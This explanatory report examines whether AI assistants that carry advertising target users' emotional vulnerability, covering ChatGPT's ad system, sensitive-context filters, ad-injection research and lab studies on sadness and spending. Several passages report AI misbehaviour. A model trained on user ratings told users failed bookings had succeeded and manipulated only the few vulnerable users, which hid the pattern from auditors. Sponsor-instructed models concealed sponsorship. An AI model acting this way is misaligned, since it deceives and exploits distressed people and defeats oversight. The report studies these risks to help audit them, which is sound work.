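# Detecting Whether AI Assistants That Carry Advertising Target Users' Emotional Vulnerability

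## What is affect-targeted persuasion, and how do ads appear in AI assistants?

Affect-targeted persuasion is commercial persuasion whose delivery, timing or wording depends on the user's emotional state. ("Affect" is psychologists' term for mood and emotion.) Salespeople have always done some of this by observing their customers. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are a new setting for it, because people write to them about grief, loneliness, illness and debt, often at length and in private, and several now carry advertising.

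Suppose a woman whose husband died in the spring is writing to an assistant late at night. She first asks how to close his phone account. A few messages later, she mentions that she has stopped sleeping and can't bear the house at weekends, and she asks for quiet places to stay within two hours' drive. An ad for a country hotel appears under the reply.

There may be nothing wrong with this, since a hotel ad would suit anyone who asked where to stay. It would be concerning if her distress affected whether the ad appeared, when it appeared, or what it said. In the first case, a cheerful couple with the same request would have seen no ad. In the second, the system might have had a suitable hotel from the start and shown it only after the message about the empty house. In the third, the couple would read "Two nights from $180" while she reads "You don't have to spend this weekend alone". Each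 of these can happen without the others. For example, a system can choose when to show an ad with fixed text, or vary the text of an ad that everyone sees at the same turn.

Ad delivery can also depend on users' emotional state in a way that benefits them, as when a company shows no ads to grieving people. So a finding that distressed and calm users see different ads does not by itself establish exploitation. One also has to know whether the difference helps or harms distressed users.

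The hotel ad in this example is a sponsored placement, meaning a labelled ad beside or below the assistant's answer. The assistant could instead have put the same hotel first in its own list of suggestions, with a line about how a change of scene can help after a loss. That would be answer steering, meaning commercial influence inside the assistant's own words, whether labelled or not. Answer steering is harder to recognise than a sponsored placement because an honest recommendation can look exactly the same.

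Answer steering does not require an ad system. Many people use a language model through a shop, bank or travel site that has built one into its service. This business, called the operator, deploys the assistant and writes the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An operator goal is a commercial aim that the operator gives the assistant and the user does not see, such as bringing up the premium plan whenever a customer mentions stress. Many operator goals are harmless, such as having a hotel chain's assistant recommend the chain's hotels, which users expect.

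### Vulnerability as a passing state

Vulnerability here means a temporary or lasting condition, such as distress, loneliness or money trouble, that makes a person easier to influence against their interest. Consumer protection has traditionally associated it with particular groups, such as children, the very old and people with cognitive impairments. The widow belongs to none of these groups, and her vulnerability may be temporary. She may have been a hard-headed buyer of hotel rooms at lunchtime that same day, and may be one again by the autumn.

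The idea that a firm could target people at vulnerable moments, rather than target vulnerable groups, owes much to *Digital Market Manipulation*, a 2014 article by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Earlier legal scholars had argued that sellers profit from biases that nearly everyone shares, for example by ending prices in 99 cents. Calo added that a firm that records its dealings with each customer can learn how and when that customer's judgement lapses, and may even be able to cause the lapse. One of his examples was a marketing study that tried to establish when women feel least attractive, so that beauty brands could time their messages to match. The women were ordinary shoppers at low moments, rather than members of a group usually considered vulnerable.

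Lasting conditions still matter, and they often make temporary ones worse. But a rule that protects only listed groups will miss most of the people who are at risk at any given time. Protecting people in temporary states requires someone to detect those states. In 2014 a firm would have had to guess at them from clicks and purchase times, but users of AI assistants often describe them directly.

### How ads came to ChatGPT

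OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it planned to show ads in ChatGPT. Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that the ads would appear at the bottom of answers for free users and for subscribers to Go, a plan that costs $8 a month. OpenAI had a clear motive, because frontier models are very expensive to run, and the Financial Times had reported that the company expected "low billions" of dollars from advertising that year.

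OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, with logged-in adults in the United States. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), pilots followed in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August the ads had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they reached 31 European countries in late August. On 21 October, OpenAI added 26 countries, for a total of 89, and said that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

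The way advertisers buy ads also changed quickly. At first OpenAI dealt directly with a small group of advertisers, who paid per thousand views. In May it opened a self-service Ads Manager, where a business can sign up, upload an ad and set a budget, and it began charging per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). It extended self-service buying to Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa on 31 August. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published the same day, reported annualised ad revenue of $1 billion, compared with the $100 million The Next Web (2026) had reported on 1 April. It also said that most campaigns now paid per click or aimed at a later outcome such as a purchase. By October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Staff could not review that many advertisers' ads by hand, and OpenAI leaves most of the reviewing to automated systems, with people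 handling the cases that look riskier.

Whether people see ads in ChatGPT depends mainly on what they pay. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. OpenAI also withholds ads from accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s and from Temporary Chats, which leave nothing in the assistant's memory. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. The ads therefore reach people who pay nothing or very little. Some of them don't use ChatGPT much, but the group presumably includes a disproportionate number of people who are short of money, which is one of the vulnerabilities at issue.

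OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes the standard ad as a card below the response with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. An auction picks the card based on advertisers' bids and how relevant each ad seems. For clicks, the guide suggests an opening maximum bid of $3 to $5. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model judges relevance by reading the user's intent across several turns. Because the advertiser writes the card's text beforehand, it is hard to reword an ad for one grieving reader, though an advertiser could presumably submit several versions and let the system choose.

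Newer formats loosen that limit. Digiday describes a carousel that OpenAI fills from retailers' product feeds, so the platform, not the advertiser, decides which items appear together. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. Users can already message an advertiser through an ad, and The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) mentions a beta test of branded AI representatives with selected US marketers. The Next Web had warned in the spring that conversational ads could blur the line between commercial and organic content more thoroughly than anything Google or Meta had tried. The warning seems fair. Anyone can photograph a card's headline and compare it with other cards, but a conversational representative can say something different to every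 customer, including something about a problem the customer has just mentioned.

### What the other companies do

Ads in chats have divided the industry; Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) called them a key sticking point among AI companies.

Google has put ads in its AI search products but held them back from its assistant, Gemini. It added ads to AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, in October 2024, and later to AI Mode, a conversational form of search. In December 2025, a report said that ads would come to the Gemini app in 2026. Dan Taylor, Google's head of global ads, replied that the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that" (9to5Google, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a reason soon afterwards. He told an interviewer that in search, Google basically knows the user's intent and can be helpful, but that an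 assistant is "a very different construct" (quoted in Search Engine Journal).

Those statements now look dated. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that in October 2026 Google expanded AI Mode ads to ten more countries and began showing them in the United States on follow-up questions as well as first ones. In December, Google DeepMind listed a job for an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app that draw on context from several messages in a chat, according to both Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, and Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*. Horne adds that Google later made the job title less explicit but left the description unchanged. A job listing is not yet a product, but Google is clearly moving toward ads based on chat context.

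Microsoft began testing ads earlier than either, in 2023, in its Bing chatbot, the forerunner of Copilot. The next year it introduced what it calls ad voice, a line in which the assistant presents the ad and ties it to the conversation. The ad is still labeled, but the assistant writes the line that introduces it and varies that line with what the user has said, so the format is somewhere between a sponsored placement and answer steering.

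In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. It made exceptions for topics such as religion, sexual orientation, politics and health, which are roughly the lasting categories that data-protection law treats as sensitive. A recent break-up or a month of loneliness does not obviously fall under any of them.

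Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took the opposite position a few days before the ChatGPT test began. In a February 2026 post, *Claude is a space to think*, it promised no ads beside conversations and no paid product placement in answers. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into the possible causes, while one with ads would also consider whether there was a chance to sell something. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so it gives up less revenue by making this promise than OpenAI would. The company may still revisit the decision, provided it explains why.

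### OpenAI's rule for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's safeguard for someone like the widow is a sensitive-context exclusion, a rule that no ads appear in conversations its systems judge emotionally or personally sensitive. Three headings in the 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) matter most here. The emotional dependence heading covers exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, or reliance on it in place of human support. A health heading covers a sensitive condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and significant mental distress in a specific person. The personal vulnerability heading is the broadest, and its examples are grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, housing instability, serious illness, urgent legal jeopardy and serious financial hardship. Other entries bar ads from conversations about a suicide or self-harm crisis and conversations that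 centre on disasters or wars.

This list is broad, and it treats vulnerability as a state, much as Calo did. If OpenAI's systems apply it as written, they won't show the widow a hotel ad that night.

How they apply it matters a great deal. They are to consider the subject of the conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether the person has disclosed a sensitive situation. OpenAI writes that "a passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible," and that framing a question as fiction or homework does not automatically make the conversation eligible. The first provision prevents a single mention of a late husband in a chat about soup from switching off the ads, but people often disclose hard things in passing. If a man asks for cheap dinners and adds that he lost his job last week, the job loss is a passing reference, yet it is the most useful detail in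 the message to anyone who wants to sell him a loan. The words "serious" and "significant", which recur in the list, also leave room for judgement.

OpenAI has also changed where ads can appear since launch. In its February launch post, it ruled out ads near any sensitive or regulated subject, giving health, mental health and politics as examples. In April it stopped blocking ads by default from conversations where people seek medical, legal or financial advice, but kept the ban for sensitive ones. So a conversation about money can now carry ads unless the person's financial trouble is serious enough to make it sensitive.

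The rules on what advertisers may sell matter more after that change. Pre-approved financial advertisers in the United States can promote credit cards, personal loans, mortgages and credit monitoring. Approved health advertisers there can promote, case by case, dietary supplements, health insurance, medical tests and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures. Licensed lawyers can advertise services that include immigration and personal injury. OpenAI disallows ads for debt settlement, credit repair, gambling, dating apps and adult companion apps, as well as health products that prey on "body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". These bans exclude some of the offers that could most harm a lonely or indebted person, but they still allow personal loans. A loan ad might be appropriate for someone who asks how to combine three card balances, but it should not appear to someone who asks because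 the rent is overdue, and the two requests can be identical until the second person explains.

The company's help page answers "No" to the question of whether ads will appear in sensitive chats, and names personal health, mental health and politics. A user who reads only that page would not learn about passing references or what changed in April. The page may be consistent with the policy if "sensitive" means whatever the policy defines as sensitive, but few readers would interpret the answer that way.

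The exclusion also applies to a single conversation. The policy has no rule for how long it lasts after a disclosure or whether it covers the same person's next chat, which leaves a considerable gap in timing. The widow might see no ads on Tuesday night, then see a hotel ad on Wednesday morning when she comes back to ask about train times.

### The case for the ads, and the difficulty of checking

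OpenAI mainly argues that advertising supports access to ChatGPT. More than a billion people use it, most of the cost of serving someone remains even if they pay nothing, and advertising lets the company offer a better free product than subscriptions alone would support. OpenAI also says that many people come to ChatGPT in the middle of a decision, when a relevant ad can be useful. Both arguments have some merit. People with no money to spare gain more than most from a capable free assistant, and someone comparing tents may well find a tent ad useful.

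The company also reported in March that the pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. This is weaker evidence against exploitation than it looks. People dismiss ads that are irrelevant or annoying, but an ad that reached someone at a low moment and persuaded them would score well on both measures.

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses, and that ChatGPT cannot see the ads on a user's screen unless the user shares one with it. If this is accurate, it rules out the crudest sort of answer steering, in which a hotel pays to be recommended. However, the conversation still influences the ads. OpenAI's claim also does not cover businesses that build their own assistants on its models and write their own instructions,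 or the possibility that commercial incentives gradually affect how a company trains its model.

Critics object that people outside the company must take all this on trust. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, wrote in the New York Times that users had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, and that advertising built on this archive could manipulate them in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand. The exclusion is supposed to prevent that, but Constantin points out that it works through software that itself judges whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable. The public policy doesn't state the threshold at which the software acts or its error rate, so the policy would be consistent with a classifier that missed one grieving user in ten or one in a thousand.

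OpenAI has reasons for some of the secrecy, since conversations are private and an exact description of the filter would help advertisers evade it. The company also says that it monitors for violations, takes reports from users and investigates what gets through, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But outsiders still have no figure for how often the filter fails. EU law will require OpenAI to keep a public ad repository from January. By Constantin's account, it will include the ads, the advertisers, the targeting parameters and the reach, but not the conversations the ads appeared beside. A user who sees an ad at a bad moment can take a screenshot but can't tell whether such misses are rare. A grieving user who sees no ad has even less evidence, because the system may have recognised her grief or there may have been no advertiser bidding.

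## How could a user's emotional state come to influence ads and answers?

A user's emotional state could come to influence ads and answers in at least six ways. An ad system can pick up distress from the conversation when it chooses an ad. A company can loosen the filter meant to protect distressed users, or use it for another purpose. The business that runs an assistant can give it a sales goal in its instructions. Software can insert ads into the answer. Training on users' ratings can teach a model to exploit people's weaknesses. Outside tools that the assistant calls can also return their own ads.

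Most of these mechanisms are already used in live products. ChatGPT matches ads to conversations and filters out sensitive ones, businesses give their assistants commercial instructions, OpenAI has trained a chat model on users' ratings, and some tools return ads. The methods described below for writing ads into answers are still research systems. Nobody has documented a user's distress leading a live assistant to sell more, or to sell harder, through any of these mechanisms. This remains possible, and researchers have produced something close to it in a simulation.

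### Matching ads to the conversation

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, ChatGPT's ad system looks up possible ads using search queries and embeddings made from the conversation. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The language model that reads the user's intent also suggests ads. Each ad goes through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement before the auction, and a last check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

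A user's emotional state can influence ads as early as the search queries the system writes. From the widow's messages, it might write "quiet hotels within two hours" or "weekend breaks after a bereavement", and the two would probably return different ads. Advertisers cannot see these queries, and OpenAI does not plan to provide reports on individual prompts (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). A hotel chain could therefore earn a lot from bereaved customers without knowing it.

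The system could also learn to show certain ads to distressed users. OpenAI says that it selects ads on "expected relevance and outcomes", and it gives advertisers tools that report what people do on their sites after a click. It uses these reports to improve campaigns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hotel ad gets 20 clicks per thousand views from calm people and 30 from people who sound distressed. If the hotel bids $4 a click, a thousand views are worth $80 in calm conversations and $120 in distressed ones. A train company bids $5 a click and gets 20 clicks per thousand views from both groups, so a thousand views of its ad are worth $100. If the auction ranks ads by bid times predicted clicks, as pay-per-click auctions commonly do, calm users see the train ad and distressed users see the hotel ad. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI, the hotel or the train company intending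 it, as long as distressed wording predicts clicks and the model has enough examples to learn the pattern.

A user's emotional state may not predict ad clicks. Grieving people, for example, might ignore ads. The exclusion for sensitive conversations also removes many of the examples the system could learn from, leaving the passing references and borderline cases that the filter lets through.

An outside auditor would look for different results between a distressed conversation and its matched control, a conversation identical except for the feature being tested. The auditor would need to repeat the comparison many times, because ad auctions vary and advertisers' budgets run out, and would also need to rule out innocent causes. For example, a long, unhappy message might get no ad only because the ad system took too long to process it. OpenAI could check much more directly by deleting the distressed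 sentences and running the ad selection again.

The wording of ads is becoming less fixed too. EconoTimes reports that a separate model writes a neutral introduction for each placement. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes an automated process that lets OpenAI modify headlines, resize images and translate text to make ads more relevant. If OpenAI used this process to make ads relevant to a particular conversation, a headline could come to reflect the user's mood. That change would at least be visible in the ad, unlike the reasons the ad won the auction.

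Smaller chatbots often get their ads from outside networks, which makes it harder to trace why a particular ad appeared. The founder of DeepAI told The Capitol Forum that its chatbot works with Koah, Thrad and others on advertising. When he was shown 11 ads that the publication had received, he said Thrad had not served them. Koah said it hadn't either.

### What 404 Media learned by buying ads

Advertisers can bring information about emotion into the system themselves. Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media ran two ads in ChatGPT to see how, as he describes in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026). Both ads warned users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats and linked to an article on the subject.

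When Cox set up the campaign, OpenAI invited him to supply "context hints" describing conversations where the ads might be relevant. He asked for people discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT chats, or current technology and AI. OpenAI's *Create ad groups for ChatGPT* tells advertisers to describe what they offer, "who it helps, or when it may be useful", and gives the example of cushioned shoes for beginners training for their first 5K. It also says that hints inform relevance and are not targeting rules. A hint like "a weekend away for people who dread being home alone" would have the same form as the shoe example. Cox didn't try such a hint, and OpenAI's reviewers might well reject one.

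He also found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. Such a list can reveal things about people that they have never told ChatGPT. A chain of funeral homes has records of which customers have recently lost someone, and a debt-advice site has records of who has asked for help. An advertiser could use these lists to reach people in a vulnerable period without any software inferring how they feel, although someone would have to do this on purpose.

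OpenAI replied that being on a list "does not, by itself, cause an ad to be shown". It said that advertisers need at least 25,000 matched users before they can aim ads at a list or adjust their bids for the people on it, and that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) includes a fuller version of the reply, in which OpenAI adds that advertisers can't see which individuals matched. OpenAI didn't answer Cox's question about whether it scrambles raw addresses on upload, as Meta does.

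The minimum list size protects against singling out one person or a small support group, but it is much less of an obstacle to a national company with a few hundred thousand customers. Shorter lists can be used only to exclude people from seeing ads. This could be beneficial if, for example, a lender used one to avoid showing loan ads to customers who have missed payments.

Cox's test showed that these tools exist and that almost anyone can use them, but it didn't measure who saw the ads. Lists also pose a problem for auditors who use sock puppets, which are simulated user accounts that an auditor controls. A sock puppet has never dealt with a funeral home, so it won't appear on the funeral home's list or see ads aimed at that list.

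### The filter that protects distressed users

The classifier behind a sensitive-context exclusion estimates who is vulnerable, which is exactly what an unscrupulous advertiser would most like to know.

Suppose the filter gives every conversation a score from 0 to 1, and the company withholds ads above 0.7. Raising that cut-off to 0.9 would allow ads in conversations that score between the two. A person has to make this decision, but they could make it because the filter was blocking too many harmless chats, without intending to target unhappy users. Such rules do change. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its rules four times between March and August.

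It would be worse if engineers reused the score in the model that predicts clicks. If vulnerability did predict clicks, a higher score would make ads more likely until it reached the cut-off, above which they would be blocked. This could happen by accident, because engineers often share useful signals between models. It could also happen across conversations. When personalisation is on, OpenAI's ad system draws on "select signals" from a person's wider use of ChatGPT, so the risk depends heavily on whether those signals can include anything derived from a sensitive chat.

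An auditor could check for targeting by writing ten versions of a conversation, from slightly glum to desperate. If the system uses its distress score only to protect users, ads should appear at a steady rate and then stop. If it also uses the score for targeting, ads should become more frequent, or more closely matched to the user's trouble, before they stop. An auditor who compared only cheerful and desperate conversations would see the ads disappear and conclude that the system only protects users.

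OpenAI's filter is live, and its policy describes using it only to withhold ads. There is no public sign that the company uses the score for anything else, but outsiders would not be able to see it if it did.

### Instructions from the business that runs the assistant

An operator goal can mention emotion explicitly, like the instruction about stressed customers and the premium plan. Such an instruction has an effect only if the model recognises stress and follows the instruction, and current models are good at both.

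Less explicit instructions are harder to judge. An operator might write "be warm and personal, and try to increase bookings". The widow could then get a reply that says her husband would have wanted her to get away and offers her a room. This is an exploitative push, meaning a reply that steers the user to an option by using the user's disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure. The operator intended to sell rooms but may never have thought about bereaved customers. It is hard to say whether anyone intended the push, because the operator set the goal but the tactic came from the model.

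The written instruction is among the best evidence an investigator could find, because it is dated, in plain language, and kept by the operator. Users normally can't see it, and asking the assistant about it is a poor substitute for reading it. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models told to favour a sponsor concealed the sponsorship.

This route now exists in ChatGPT too. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents, which people can chat with after clicking an ad. Users know that a business sponsors the agent, but they can't tell from this what the business has instructed the agent to do when a customer is distressed. OpenAI says that advertisers have no access to users' chats. If that holds for these agents, they can learn about a customer's troubles only from the customer, but people in distress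 often volunteer that information.

### Ads written into the answer

Researchers have built several systems that put ads inside the assistant's own words. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, describe one that acts while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. AdSteer alters some of those probabilities, as follows:

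1. Before any user arrives, the system gives each ad a set of short phrases called anchors, which describe what a person might want. The anchors for ProWritingAid, a writing tool, include "improve analytical writing".
2. When a question comes in, the system finds the anchors closest to it in meaning and selects their ads.
3. It arranges the brand names and other keywords from those ads in a tree, so that it can tell at every token whether the model has begun to write one.
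4. It waits. The model writes normally until it happens to produce the first token of a keyword and then a second token that also fits.
5. It raises the probability of the tokens that would continue the keyword.
6. It stops when the keyword is complete, when the text goes elsewhere, or when the push has faded.

In step 5, AdSteer multiplies the probability of each eligible token by e^b, where b is the strength of the push, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the next piece of a brand name had a 20% chance and b is 1, its chance becomes about 40%. A small neural network sets b for each token by predicting an immediate strength, α, and a decay factor, λ, between 0 and 1. The value of b is the current α multiplied by all the earlier λs, so the push tends to fade. Lin and colleagues train this network with a reward that rises with the commercial value of the keywords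 mentioned and with how natural they are, as measured by the original model. The reward falls as the steered probabilities move further from the original ones.

A user's distress could influence the ads through the anchors, if an advertiser chose one like "can't face the weekend alone", or through the small network, which reads the language model's internal state and so has access to the mood of the conversation. But the reward depends on mentions and fluency, not on how the reader reacts, so training is unlikely to teach AdSteer to push harder on unhappy people, except where unhappiness happens to make a brand easier to work in. On GEM-Bench, a benchmark for advertising in model answers, AdSteer scored 14.1% higher on average than the strongest rival methods. Those scores measure the quality of the text and the ad, not who ends up buying.

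*PILA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, which leaves the original model unchanged. The assistant finishes an ad-free answer, and a second, smaller model rewrites it to include the ad. A setting called ρ controls how prominent the ad is. At zero, the second model behaves as it was trained to, and higher values exaggerate what it learned from its roughly 25,000 training examples. The operator can change ρ without retraining. Zhang and colleagues propose using it to balance user experience and ad exposure, but a company could just as easily tie it to the time of night or to a vulnerability score.

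The concern would be training a system with a reward based on how people respond. In *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a model that takes a user's question and an answer containing an ad and predicts the reader's intent to click. They had no real click records, so they used a language model to score ads on six features, including urgency and warmth, and a formula to combine the scores with the personalities of 30 simulated readers. The predictor agreed with people's preferences in 86% of paired comparisons, and they suggest using it to train systems that write ads. It averages over the simulated readers and contains no measure of mood. But if a company retrained it on real clicks, and lonely people clicked more on warm ads, a system trained to score well on the predictor would learn to write warmer ads for lonely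 users.

Someone has to install any of these systems, so the advertising can't be an accident, but its dependence on emotion could be. AdSteer would leave little evidence except a brand name appearing somewhat more often than it should, and an investigator would have to repeat many conversations to detect that. PILA leaves far better evidence if the company keeps it: the answer before the ad was inserted, the answer afterward, and tags marking the inserted words. Neither is a commercial product. The closest thing in live use is Microsoft's ad voice, a line the assistant writes to introduce an ad.

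### Training on what users like

A model can also learn to exploit people without any ads or sales instructions. Companies train assistants partly on feedback, and if that feedback comes from users, the model learns to do whatever gets their approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when it is trained on user ratings. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and rate its replies. Over repeated rounds, they trained it towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on personal decisions, and political questions. The model reliably learned harmful ways to win approval, such as telling users that a failed booking had gone through,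 or encouraging a damaging habit that the user wanted to keep.

The researchers then made most of the simulated users resistant, so that only 2% would reward manipulation. The model learned to recognise those few from what they wrote and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 100 random conversations from such a system would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

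This 2024–25 result comes from a small model and artificial users, some of whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. It shows that training can produce targeting nobody asked for, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice. The ratings also represented approval rather than purchases.

Later evidence is relevant to both of those limits. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release. The company said the model had become too eager to please, validating doubts and urging impulsive actions, and that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. So the basic mechanism has operated in a live product, though OpenAI described a general change in behaviour, not one aimed at vulnerable people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated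 customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%.

If a company trained an assistant on purchases, evidence of emotional targeting would be in the training records and in changes between successive versions of the model, not in a suspicious instruction or an ad server's log. To find the affected users, auditors would have to write conversations as several kinds of vulnerable people, because an average over ordinary users would hide them.

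### Ads that come back from tools

Assistants increasingly call outside tools to search, compare prices or make bookings, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool's output is added to the model's input. If that output includes a paid item, the model's answer may leave it out, or include it with or without a note that it was paid for. A labelled ad can thus become answer steering without any involvement from the company that made the model.

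In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues contacted every public MCP server they could find, and 101,363 addresses responded with a list of their tools. They found evidence of advertising at 579 of these, or 0.57%. When they sent test queries to tools that were safe to call, 226 servers returned ads. On about half of those, the server's owner had inserted the ads without an advertising network. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and nearly two-thirds of the links hid where they led.

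They also tested whether the ads depended on the query. They sent each of 171 tools queries on two topics, each in a plain version and in one with a different purpose, such as buying the item. Repeating a query brought back almost the same ads, with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. Changing the topic reduced the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the purpose reduced it by 0.40. Results varied a good deal across tools, and changing the topic made no difference for 45% of them.

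They did not test emotional wording. But if adding "buy" to a query can replace many of the ads, adding "since my husband died" might too. A tool receives those words only if the assistant includes them in the query it writes. The assistant might ask a travel tool for "quiet hotels, two hours from home", or it might add that the guest is recently widowed to get better results. An assistant that was only trying to help could therefore reveal a person's grief to a seller.

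The query and the response are both text, so a company that logs its assistant's tool calls has a complete record of what the assistant disclosed and what came back. Outsiders can test part of this without an assistant by sending an open tool the same request with and without the sad detail and comparing the ads. They can't do that with the 159,724 addresses that Pouryousef and colleagues found behind a login, because those show ads only to their own users.

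## Does emotional state make people easier to sell to?

Emotional state seems to affect what people will pay. In laboratory experiments, sad people have offered more than others for small goods, though the effect is modest and the evidence comes from a few small studies. Software can recognise many emotional states from what people write, but no public field experiment seems to have tested whether a company sells more by showing ads when people are distressed.

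These claims are easy to confuse. A hotel chain might know that sad people pay more for water bottles and that the widow is sad, and still gain nothing by advertising to her on a bad night. She might ignore the ad, or she might have booked a room anyway.

### Sadness and spending in the laboratory

The best-known experiment is by Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004), in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*. They recruited 199 people, mostly students at Carnegie Mellon University, for what looked like two unrelated studies. In the first, each participant watched a film clip of about four minutes. Some saw a boy's mentor die, some saw a man use a filthy toilet, and some saw fish on the Great Barrier Reef. The first two groups then wrote about how they would feel in that situation, and the third wrote about their daily activities.

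The second study used a set of highlighter pens. Half the participants already had a set and chose, on each of 28 lines, between keeping it and trading it for an amount of cash, from 50 cents to $14. The other half had no pens and chose between getting the set and getting the same amounts of cash. The researchers then carried out the choice on one randomly selected line, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. The line where someone switched to cash shows roughly what the pens were worth to them.

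In the neutral group, owners wanted $4.80 on average to give up the pens, while non-owners valued them at $3.70. Owners normally value an item more than non-owners do. Sadness reversed this gap, because sad non-owners valued the pens about 30% more than neutral non-owners did, and sad owners accepted less. Disgust lowered both prices. The increase among sad non-owners, the result people usually cite, was at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), while the fall in selling prices was clearer.

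Lerner and colleagues explain this by what each emotion makes people want to do. Sadness comes from loss and helplessness and makes people want to change their circumstances, which they can do by buying something or getting rid of something. Disgust makes them want to get rid of what they have and take in nothing new. If this is right, "negative emotion" is too broad a category to predict spending. The selling result may also matter for people in money trouble, who might accept too little for a car or a ring when they are sad.

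Four years later, *Misery is not Miserly* (Cryder, Lerner and colleagues, 2008) reported a smaller version in which people spent money they already had. The researchers paid 33 participants $10 each, showed them either the sad clip or the reef clip, and had them all write a short essay about themselves. Participants then chose whether to buy an insulated water bottle at prices from $0 to $10. On average, sad participants were willing to pay $2.11 and neutral participants $0.56.

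The researchers also counted how often each person wrote "I", "me", "my" or "myself". Sadness was associated with higher prices only among people who used these words often. The researchers suggest that sadness combined with self-focus makes people feel diminished, and that a new possession partly makes up for this. The finding could be relevant to AI assistants because people who describe their troubles to one at length are writing something similar to that essay.

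The result is weak evidence, though. The study had only 17 sad participants and 14 neutral ones after the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the task. The researchers measured self-focus but did not assign it at random, so people who wrote "I" more often may have differed in other ways. The effect was also suspiciously large. Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, was 1.41, about three times the figure for the 2004 experiment. With so few people, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 2.2, and small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects.

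### Replications and null results

Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, repeated the 2004 experiment with different films and a water bottle instead of pens. Among their 111 students, those who watched a sad clip valued the bottle at $6.42 on average, compared with $5.35 for those who watched a neutral one (d = 0.40, p = 0.04). If the true effect is that size, a randomly chosen person from the sad group would value the bottle more than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if sadness made no difference.

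They had also offered half the students popcorn and a drink, expecting a treat to weaken the effect of sadness, but it didn't. The gap was $1.56 among students who got the offer and $0.61 among those who didn't. The difference between those gaps could easily be chance, but the students who didn't get the offer were in the condition closest to the original experiment, and their result alone is weak.

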